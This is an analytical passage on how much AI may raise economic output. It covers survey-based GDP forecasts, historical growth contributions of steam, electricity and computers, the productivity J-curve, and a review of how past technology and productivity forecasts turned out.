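Only about 3 percent of the 4,866 experts the institute contacted completed the survey. Of the 69 economists who took part, only two came from the institute's group of especially prominent economists, such as Nobel laureates. The participating economists were younger and more often European than those invited. Weighting the answers to correct for experience and region hardly changed the results, but it cannot correct for any unusual interest in AI among the respondents.

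The researchers suggest that respondents may also have kept their forecasts too close to past growth rates, which the questionnaire displayed prominently next to the questions. This would bias the forecasts for the rapid scenario most, because that scenario has no precedent.

A separate panel of experts answered a shorter version of the main survey in February 2026. The panel's median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20 percent chance, compared with 10 percent for the median economist in the main survey. The institute sees this as early evidence that people now expect faster progress. The gap is at least as likely to reflect who took part, because a similarly broad panel in June 2025 had already expected 22 percent of experts to choose the rapid scenario.

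The February panel's economists forecast annual growth in 2045–49 of 3.0 percent overall and 4.0 percent under the rapid scenario, each half a percentage point higher than in the main survey. On these forecasts, the economy would be about 20 percent larger by 2050 under the rapid scenario than in the overall forecast. The gap is smaller than the main survey's 25 percent because the panel's economists expected less growth in 2025–29 under the rapid scenario, 3.0 percent a year instead of 3.3.

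AI's best score on the Remote Labor Index has risen from 2.5 to 41 percent since the main survey began. For digital work, the slow scenario now looks much less likely than the 39 percent chance economists gave it. But better AI alone would not raise the output gain they forecast to 20 percent within a decade. An economist who became certain of the rapid scenario, and changed nothing else, would expect a gain of only about 14 percent over the slow scenario by 2035. To expect more, economists would also have to change their minds about how fast firms can use such AI.

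No group has a proven record on questions like these. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on geopolitical questions, and nobody has yet been able to check a 25-year growth forecast involving technology of this kind. The institute also asked for forecasts of US growth and productivity in 2026 and of the largest AI company's revenue at the end of that year. The results, due in 2027, will be a first test, though one year of growth is weak evidence about 2050.

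### From the public's answers to an 8.6 percent gain

In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults through the polling company Morning Consult. They asked five questions about AI and work but did not ask for a GDP forecast. Instead, they converted each person's answers into inputs for the model behind their 2030 scenarios and calculated the GDP that those inputs imply.

For the exposed share, respondents said when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, from routine business emails to a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Someone who expected AI to do six of the eight by 2030 got:

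exposed share = 6/8 × 0.95 × 0.62 = 44 percent

The 0.95 allows for cognitive work that people will still do in person, and 0.62 is the share of employment in cognitive occupations. The other questions covered how much of the work that AI can do would be given to it, whether AI would do that work alone, how much time AI saves, and how long a displaced worker would take to find a job in a new occupation.

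| Model input for 2030 | Median answer | Middle half | Substantial scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share | 44% | 20–59% | 30% |
| Diffusion share | 40% | 22–61% | 40% |
| Share of AI use that is automation | 47% | 25–65% | 75% |
| Task-level gain in output per hour | 55% | 9–177% | 57% |
| Months to find a job in a new occupation | 8 | 5–20 | 6 |

In the median result, GDP is 8.6 percent above the no-AI path by 2030, and the middle half of results runs from 3 to 19 percent. So more than a quarter of respondents' answers imply less than half the gain in the substantial scenario, and fewer than a quarter imply a gain of 20 percent or more.

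Anthropic's web page gives 10 percent for the typical respondent, whereas calculating a result for each person and taking the median gives 8.6 percent. The 10 percent figure may instead be based on the five median answers, which give about 10 percent when entered together into the model's approximate equations.

These results come from 3,259 people, fewer than a third of the sample. Korinek and colleagues left out people who had been randomly assigned to answer about 2027 instead of 2030, which does not bias the results. But they also had to leave out everyone who was unsure about any of the five inputs, and people with no firm view of AI may differ from the rest.

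The exposed share depends heavily on which tasks people are asked about. On the eight-task measure, the median worker in a cognitive occupation expected AI to be able to do 71 percent of cognitive work by 2030. When asked about their own jobs, the same group put the figure at 27 percent of their working hours. Using 27 percent for everyone, with the other median answers unchanged, would lower the gain from about 10 percent to about 4 percent. People may underestimate how replaceable their own work is, but they know it much better than they know contract law or scientific research.

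The question about time savings concerned a task that suits today's AI well, which overstates the average gain across all the work AI touches. But the model uses the answer for 2030, which understates the gain by assuming no progress in the meantime. People also judge such savings poorly, as METR's first trial with experienced developers showed. About 30 percent of respondents expected no time saving, while 49 percent expected AI to cut the time by at least half.

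The rest of the 8.6 percent comes from the researchers' own assumptions. For example, they assume the same supply of capital and the same number of new tasks for people for every respondent, matching the substantial scenario. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about GDP directly, their median forecast was growth of 2.4 percent a year, which would make the economy only about 2 percent larger by 2030 than growth of 2 percent a year would. An 8.6 percent gain would require average growth of about 3.7 percent a year. The two surveys took place more than five months apart, but much of the difference is probably because few people work out what their beliefs about AI would mean for the whole economy.

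## Earlier general-purpose technologies: forecasts and outcomes

Economists have estimated how much steam, electricity and computers added to output. They call these general-purpose technologies because people use them throughout the economy and build further inventions on them. Some past forecasts about technology and productivity have also reached their target dates, so they can be checked, unlike the growth forecasts for 2050.

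### What earlier technologies added

Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated steam's contribution to labour productivity in Britain. Two years earlier, Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, had done the same for electricity and US output. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013), in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, cover computers, software and communications equipment in the United States. All three papers add up two effects:

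contribution to annual growth = (income share of the new equipment × growth in the amount of it) + (output share of the industry that supplies it × that industry's TFP growth)

The first term explains why new technologies start slowly. Between 1850 and 1870, steam engines accounted for 1.2 percent of British income and steam power per worker grew by 5.2 percent a year. This increase in steam power added 0.06 percentage points to annual growth. In the late 1990s, computer hardware accounted for a similar share of US income, 1.8 percent, but the amount of hardware grew by 36 percent a year, which added 0.65 points.

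The table gives the total contribution of each technology and the gain to which it compounds.

| Technology | Period | Points of growth a year | Gain over the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1830 | 0.01–0.02 | 1% |
| Steam, Britain | 1830–1850 | 0.20 | 4% |
| Steam, Britain | 1850–1870 | 0.38 | 8% |
| Steam, Britain | 1870–1910 | 0.21 | 9% |
| Electricity, United States | 1899–1919 | 0.35 | 7% |
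| Electricity, United States | 1919–1929 | 0.98 | 10% |
| Computers, United States | 1974–1995 | 0.77 | 18% |
| Computers, United States | 1995–2004 | 1.50 | 14% |
| Computers, United States | 2004–2012 | 0.64 | 5% |
| A 20% gain in ten years | | 1.8 | 20% |
| A 30% gain in ten years | | 2.6 | 30% |

Steam added a total of about 23 percent over 150 years, electricity 18 percent over 30 years and computers 42 percent over 38 years. Computers passed the 20 percent mark around 1996, 22 years after the estimates begin. Steam passed it in the late 1890s, well over a century after James Watt patented his improved engine.

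A gain of 20 to 30 percent would therefore be normal for a technology of this importance over a generation, but unprecedented within ten years. Computers came closest, but even their best rate, sustained for a full decade, would have raised output by 16 percent. AI would have to add about a fifth more per year than computers did at their peak to raise output by 20 percent in ten years, and three quarters more to raise it by 30 percent.

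The three sets of figures are only roughly comparable. The electricity estimate counts all growth in equipment instead of growth per worker, and it applies the capital shares of 1925 to the whole period, which makes it too high for the early years. The computer estimates use better price statistics, which treat a faster computer as a larger quantity of equipment. Nobody has made the same adjustment for steam engines or electric motors. Crafts calculates that it adds a little under 0.2 percentage points a year to the computer figures before the mid-1990s. Without it, computers in that period would look about as important as electricity was from 1899 to 1929.

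Unlike an output uplift, the historical figures do not compare the economy with how it would have developed without the technology. Growth accounting credits steam with all the income from steam engines, although many mills would otherwise have run on water power. According to a study that Crafts cites, British national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1 percent lower if Watt had never invented his engine. But the steam and computer estimates also leave out spillovers, such as the benefits of industries clustering in large cities, so the true gain could have been larger.

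A technology can produce a large uplift in output without making growth noticeably faster, because it may replace older technologies whose contributions are shrinking. Computers supplied more than a third of US productivity growth between 2004 and 2012, when growth was slow. If AI replaces part of that contribution as it fades, output could end up far higher than it would have been without AI, even though growth looks normal.

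### Why the gains took so long

Steam power cost a Manchester textile mill about £20 per horsepower a year in both 1800 and 1830, but only £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910. High-pressure steam used much less coal but required stronger boilers, and mills could not use it profitably until the 1840s. Steam did not match water as a source of power in Britain until 1830, and its largest contribution to growth came about 80 years after Watt's patent. More than two thirds of that contribution came from railways. Even in 1870, mining and cotton mills used almost half of all steam power.

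Existing factories held up electricity more than its cost did. A typical factory had one large steam engine that turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. At first, owners often replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. The large gains came from unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. Owners could then place machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft, and put up lighter, cheaper buildings.

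Electric motors and lighting did not reach half of their potential users until the 1920s, about 40 years after the first commercial power stations opened. The economic historian Paul David, quoted in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, attributes the delay mainly to the fact that it was unprofitable to replace "still serviceable manufacturing plants" built for water and steam power.

TFP growth in US manufacturing then rose from 0.5 percent a year in 1899–1919 to 5.3 percent in 1919–29. David and Gavin Wright found that TFP growth accelerated more in industries that adopted unit drive more widely, and their results imply that unit drive added 2.4 percentage points a year to manufacturing TFP growth. Since manufacturing made up about 30 percent of the economy, Crafts estimates that unit drive accounted for 0.7 of the 0.98 points a year that electricity contributed in the 1920s. This is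 the least certain part of the estimate, because factories that installed new motors probably modernized in other ways too. Without unit drive's contribution, electricity's gain for the decade would be about 3 percent instead of 10.

The gains from computers also had to wait until firms reorganized their offices. According to IMF (2025), steam required firms to move workers into factories, electricity required new production lines, and computing required new ways of running a firm's administration. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*, David defended this parallel against critics who thought electrification and computerization had little in common.

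The computer boom also shows how easy it is to overstate a technology's contribution to productivity growth. In *Explaining a Productive Decade* (2007), Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh found that US productivity growth rose again after 2000, from 2.5 to 2.9 percent a year, while the contribution of computers fell from 1.8 to 1.1 percentage points. Industries whose profits had fallen most tended to have the largest productivity gains, which suggests that cost-cutting was partly responsible. Gains of this kind end once firms have laid off their surplus staff.

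The surge had ended by 2004, and productivity growth fell from 3.1 percent a year to 1.6, its rate before 1995. In his 2013 comment *Will history repeat itself?*, the economist Chad Syverson pointed out that growth also slowed partway through electrification and then accelerated again. If computers follow the same course, AI could account for part of a second acceleration. But the similarity between these two growth patterns is weak evidence of how AI will affect growth.

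### The productivity J-curve

Reorganizing a business also distorts productivity statistics while it is under way, as Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Suppose a firm with 100 employees makes 100 units a year, then assigns ten of them to redesign its work around a new technology. The firm now makes 90 units, so its measured productivity falls by 10 percent. But the ten employees have produced better procedures, trained staff and usable data, which will benefit the firm for years. National accounts record a new machine as output but leave out most of these intangible investments.

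Suppose the ten employees later go back to their old jobs, and the firm makes 120 units. Measured productivity rises by a third, from 90 to 120, although output is only 20 percent higher than at the start. Part of that 20 percent is just the return on the year of redesign. Measured productivity first falls below its true level and then catches up or overshoots, tracing a J-shaped curve.

In general, the statistics understate productivity growth while firms are rapidly increasing their intangible investment, because the accounts miss more output than input. The statistics overstate it later, when firms invest less but use the intangible capital they have built up.

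Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated the missing capital from share prices. If investors value firms at far more than their recorded assets, and the gap is larger at firms with more computers, the gap may reflect intangible capital that goes with the computers. After including the intangibles connected to hardware and software, they found that US TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official figure. The method assumes that investors value firms correctly, so a stock market bubble could be mistaken for intangible capital.

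Oliner and colleagues had found a similar pattern with a different method. They cite an estimate that the US accounts missed about $1 trillion a year of intangible investment in 2000–03, nearly as much as all the business investment they included. Adding intangibles raises estimated productivity growth in the late 1990s and lowers it after 2000. However, Oliner and colleagues inferred intangible investment from firms' computer capital, so the timing partly follows from their assumptions.

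Given the J-curve, weak productivity figures in the first years of AI are equally compatible with a large gain later and with no gain at all, since ten employees who spend a year on a redesign reduce output that year whether or not the redesign succeeds. The J-curve also does not make a forecast of 20 percent more GDP within ten years easier to meet, because if growth is low at first, it has to be even higher in the remaining years.

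### Forecasts of productivity growth

Forecasts of overall productivity growth are the easiest to check, because official statistics measure the same thing. In *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence*, Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh (2007) collected projections by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic forecasts for the US Congress. In January 1997, CBO expected output per hour to grow by 1.2 percent a year over the next decade, but it grew by about 2.7 percent a year. After ten years, output per hour was about 16 percent higher than projected, an error not much smaller than the low end of the 20 to 30 percent gains now predicted for AI.

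CBO had poor data to work with because the computer boom had begun before official statistics showed it. The first estimate of productivity growth for 1996 was 0.8 percent. The estimate rose to 1.9 percent a year later and to 2.7 percent by 2007.

By January 2001, CBO had more than doubled its ten-year growth projection, to 2.7 percent a year. Together, the figures of Oliner and Byrne and their colleagues imply that growth averaged about 2.3 percent from 2000 to 2012. It was somewhat higher over the ten years that CBO's projection covered, because 2011 and 2012 were weak. The projection was fairly accurate on average, but growth was well above it at first and well below it later.

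Specialists' forecasts were no more accurate once they had data on the boom. In 2007, Jorgenson and colleagues expected productivity growth of about 2.5 percent a year for the next decade and saw little evidence that the slow growth of the 1970s and 1980s would return. Oliner and colleagues expected 2.25 percent. Productivity grew by only 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Over ten years, that gap leaves output per hour 7 to 10 percent lower than forecast. The 2008 financial crisis explains part of the error, but growth had slowed before it.

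All these forecasts stayed close to the growth of the preceding years. Forecasters in the 1970s also kept assuming that the trend of the previous two decades would continue, according to CBO (2002). The usual method encourages this. Official long-run projections assume that the economy returns to its estimated trend, so they leave out any future change in the trend itself, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Long-Term Economic Growth and Budget Projections*.

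CBO also reviews its own record systematically. CBO (2013) found that its five-year forecasts of US output growth since the early 1980s differed from actual growth by 1.2 percentage points a year, or about 6 percent of GDP over five years. Both this report and CBO (2023) list changes in productivity trends among the main causes of error, and the later report found that all the forecasters it compared had missed key developments. Recessions and oil prices account for some of these errors, so the 6 percent does not measure errors in predicting technology alone.

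The no-AI path is also a forecast of this kind. Oliner and colleagues used a statistical model of the trend to give a range of 1.25 to 3.25 percent a year around their central estimate. After ten years, output per hour at the top of that range would be 22 percent higher than at the bottom. Economists therefore won't be able to identify a 20 percent gain from AI just by comparing GDP in 2036 with a projection from today. They will also need to trace the gain to the firms and industries that use AI.

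### Forecasts about particular technologies

Forecasts for a single technology are harder to check because nobody observes the economy without it. The economist Robert Gordon argued in *Does the "New Economy" Measure up to the Great Inventions* (2000) that computers and the Internet did not compare with inventions such as electricity and the combustion engine. He expected little from the Internet in particular, because people mostly used it for things they already did in other ways. Much of the investment was also defensive. A bookshop chain that opened a website to keep customers from switching to Amazon protected its own sales without adding much to national sales.

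Gordon argued that the productivity revival had not raised trend TFP growth in the 88 percent of the economy outside durable manufacturing. The Wilson Quarterly's *Is the New Economy History?* quotes him as suggesting that the computer's greatest benefits might lie "a decade or more in the past, not in the future". He was wrong about the next few years. Computers made their largest contribution between 1995 and 2004, and TFP growth outside the computer industry averaged 0.9 points a year, compared with 0.1 before. He was right that the boom would not last, but several years too early. From 2004 to 2012, TFP growth outside the computer industry fell back to almost zero, and computers contributed less than they had before 1995.

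Alice Rivlin and Robert Litan of the Brookings Institution made a more optimistic forecast for the Internet. They asked specialists in eight sectors how much the most advanced firms were saving and what would happen if others caught up. *The Economy and the Internet* (Rivlin and Litan, 2001) reports, for example, that processing a health insurance claim cost $10 to $15 on paper and might cost 2 to 4 cents online. The network equipment maker Cisco estimated its own savings at more than 5 percent of costs, and one specialist used that figure to project savings of 1 to 2 percent for all manufacturers over five years.

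Rivlin reported in *The "New Economy"* that the sector estimates added up to an extra 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points of productivity growth a year for five years. This is a total gain of only 1.3 to 2.5 percent, although the savings on individual tasks were as dramatic as many now reported for AI. Productivity did grow quickly over the following years, but no one has separated the Internet's share from cost-cutting and other causes. The forecast looks reasonable, but the evidence doesn't support a much stronger conclusion.

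The retail forecast is easier to check. Online shops had about 1 percent of US retail sales in 2000, and the retailing specialist thought they were unlikely to exceed 10 percent in the foreseeable future. They passed 10 percent around 2019, so the forecast was a good guide to the decade after 2000 but not to how far online shopping could eventually grow.

The consultancy McKinsey's research institute published a much larger estimate in *Disruptive technologies* (2013). It estimated that automating knowledge work could have an economic impact of $5.2 to $6.7 trillion a year by 2025, or about 4 to 6 percent of world GDP in that year. US executives attributed a 0.6 percent gain to AI in 2025. The same percentage gain worldwide would have been about $0.7 trillion.

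This comparison suggests that McKinsey's figure was several times too high for 2025, but the comparison is unfair because McKinsey estimated what the technology could be worth if people used it widely, and included consumer benefits that GDP doesn't count. The report also identified the right technology almost ten years before ChatGPT, and it was much more useful as a guide to what software would be able to do than as a forecast of output.

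In 2015, McKinsey estimated the potential value of the Internet of Things, meaning machines and objects with sensors and network connections, and, unusually, it later checked its estimate. The 2015 range was $3.9 to $11.1 trillion a year by 2025. In 2021, McKinsey estimated that the world had captured $1.6 trillion in 2020, near the low end of its earlier scenarios, and gave a new range of $5.5 to $12.6 trillion for 2030. The new maximum is close to the old one but applies to a date five years later. Growth at a constant annual rate from the 2020 figure to the new range would put the value in 2025 at $3.0 to $4.5 trillion, which is mostly below the original range and less than half of its maximum.

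### Interim scores for two AI forecasts

Two widely quoted AI forecasts are for 2030, which is still four years away. The accounting and consulting firm PwC, in *Sizing the prize* (2017), estimated that AI could make world GDP up to 14 percent higher in 2030. It attributed more than half of the gain to consumers buying more and better products, and the rest to productivity. McKinsey's *Notes from the AI frontier* (2018) projected an extra 1.2 percentage points of world growth a year until 2030, which compounds to about 16 percent.

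AI's contribution to output is far behind both forecasts. Suppose AI had already raised world output by 2 percent by the end of 2026, which is generous given what firms report. To meet PwC's figure, it would have to add 2.8 percentage points a year for the next four years, almost doubling the world's usual growth of about 3 percent. McKinsey's figure would require 3.2 points a year. McKinsey expected AI's contribution to start slowly and speed up later, so a low figure in 2026 is weaker evidence against its forecast than it would be if McKinsey had expected steady gains. But even the substantial scenario of Korinek and colleagues gives a gain of only 8.3 percent for the United States at the start of 2030, and the world would probably gain less. Output would come near either forecast only under something close to their extreme scenario.

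McKinsey's adoption forecast has held up much better. McKinsey predicted that about 70 percent of companies would use at least one type of AI by 2030, and in a recent survey in four rich countries, 69 percent already did. But output can rise only slightly even when adoption is widespread.

The table puts all the forecasts together. The last column says how closely the outcome matches what the forecast was about.

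| Forecast | Date | Horizon | Prediction | Outcome | Comparability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | 1997 | 10 years | Productivity growth of 1.2% a year | About 2.7% a year | High |
| Gordon | 2000 | None given | Greatest gains from computers may be past | Contribution peaked in 1995–2004, then more than halved | Medium: no figure or date |
| CBO | 2001 | 10 years | Productivity growth of 2.7% a year | About 2.3% a year in 2000–12, somewhat more over the first 10 years | High |
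| Rivlin and Litan | 2001 | 5 years | Internet adds 0.25–0.5 points a year | Fast growth, but the Internet's share is unknown | Low |
| Oliner and colleagues | 2007 | Coming years | Productivity growth of 2.25% a year | 1.5% a year in 2007–19 | High |
| Jorgenson and colleagues | 2007 | 10 years | Productivity growth of 2.5% a year | 1.5% a year in 2007–19 | Medium: broader measure of output |
| McKinsey, knowledge work | 2013 | 2025 | $5.2–6.7 trillion a year | Perhaps $0.7 trillion in GDP | Low: potential value, including benefits outside GDP |
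| McKinsey, Internet of Things | 2015 | 2025 | $3.9–11.1 trillion a year | $1.6 trillion in 2020 | Medium: McKinsey's own measure, five years early |
| PwC, AI | 2017 | 2030 | World GDP up to 14% higher | Far behind in 2026 | High, but unfinished |
| McKinsey, AI | 2018 | 2030 | World GDP about 16% higher | Far behind in 2026 | High, but unfinished |

### Size, timing and definition

The official forecasts were too low in 1997 and too high in 2007. Economists do not consistently overestimate or underestimate productivity growth. Rivlin, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, said that economists have "abysmal track records" at predicting changes in the pace of technology and its effect on productivity.

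The consultancies' forecasts all erred in the same direction, and much of the error was in timing. Most of the uses of connected machines that McKinsey described do exist, but companies adopted them more slowly than it had assumed. A ten-year delay matters little when judging whether a technology is important, but it can be enough to make a forecast of output by a fixed date wrong.

Another part of the gap arises because McKinsey counted benefits outside GDP, such as the time drivers save when sensors help them avoid traffic jams. Rivlin and Litan expected the Internet to reduce medical errors and give shoppers more choice, and they warned that many such benefits would not appear in GDP. They also distinguished lower prices from higher productivity. If online price comparison forces a shop to cut its profit margin, customers gain what the shop loses, and the economy produces no more. An AI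 forecast that adds up the value to users can therefore be correct even if GDP rises by much less.

Some forecasts were wrong about size even though they covered the right measure and the right period. CBO's 1997 projection, for example, was wrong by more than half.

### Whether AI is a different case

Steam, electricity and computers are remembered because they succeeded. Averaging only over such successes overstates the expected gain from a new technology, so a fair comparison would also include technologies that once looked equally promising but had little effect. In 2013, for example, Byrne and colleagues mentioned 3D printing, smartphones and Google as developments whose economic consequences were hard to foresee, and 3D printing has since had little visible effect on national productivity. Even the successes had less effect than their fame suggests. Crafts quotes the economic historian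 Robert Fogel's conclusion that "no single innovation was vital for economic growth in the nineteenth century".

The forecasts people remember are not a fair sample either. People notice spectacular figures from consultancies and pessimistic forecasts that turned out to be wrong, but soon forget cautious forecasts that came roughly true. The ten forecasts in the table can therefore show what kinds of errors occur, but not how often.

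Selection matters less for AI than it did a few years ago. AI already has hundreds of millions of users and measurable effects on some kinds of work, so it has passed the stage at which many promising technologies fail. It is still unclear whether its gains will arrive faster than those of earlier general-purpose technologies.

Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, concluded that steam, electricity and computing all had large effects after a delay, which was substantial for steam and electricity. In the University of Sussex's *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers*, he called a similar delay for AI "quite plausible", because firms again have to reorganize, train people and make complementary investments.

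The delay before the peak has shortened, from about 80 years after Watt's engine to 40 years after the first power stations and roughly 25 years after the first microprocessors. If AI's peak came 10 to 15 years after ChatGPT, its strongest decade would begin in the 2030s. But three cases are too few for a reliable trend, and the result depends on the starting date. Counting from the first neural networks of the 1950s, AI has already taken longer than electricity did.

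A better reason to expect AI to take effect quickly is that it spreads as software. In David's account of electrification, the main obstacle was that owners had to abandon factories that still worked. An insurer can give thousands of employees access to a new AI model in a day, on equipment it already owns, and the model improves without further effort by the insurer. Steam engines, by contrast, hardly got cheaper to run for thirty years.

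This advantage applies only to access. Factories could also replace a steam engine with electric motors quickly, but that alone achieved little. An insurer's equivalent of the old factory is its approval rules, databases and division of work among departments, all designed around the speed at which people read and write. Replacing them requires no demolition, so it should take less than 40 years, but it still takes management time and might fail. New companies can skip this step, and if they win customers quickly, the economy could reorganize faster than its established firms do.

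AI may also replace human labour much more broadly than earlier technologies did. Those technologies replaced workers such as hand-loom weavers and typists, but only in a limited range of tasks, and other work still depended on people. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, accepts that general-purpose technologies normally transform economies gradually, but argues that AI could be revolutionary if it eventually supplants human labour. The small income shares that limited the effects of steam and computers would then no longer be a guide, because AI systems could earn a large part of the income that now goes to workers. An AI that can do most of the reorganizing itself would also remove a cause of past delays.

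The record of computers is a close comparison for AI that mainly helps people with digital work, and by that comparison a 20 percent rise in output in ten years looks optimistic. No earlier technology closely matches AI that does most digital work on its own, so the record is little help in estimating the size of the eventual gain. It is still relevant to how fast the gain would arrive, because customers, regulators and suppliers would still be people.

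AI could also have its largest effect through research. Crafts argues that the essence of the Industrial Revolution was "the invention of a new method of invention" rather than fast productivity growth in the short run. Britain's TFP growth averaged only about 0.3 percent a year from 1780 to 1831 and rose to 0.75 percent over the following four decades. If AI changes research in a similar way, its effect on output in the first ten years could be a poor guide to its eventual effect.
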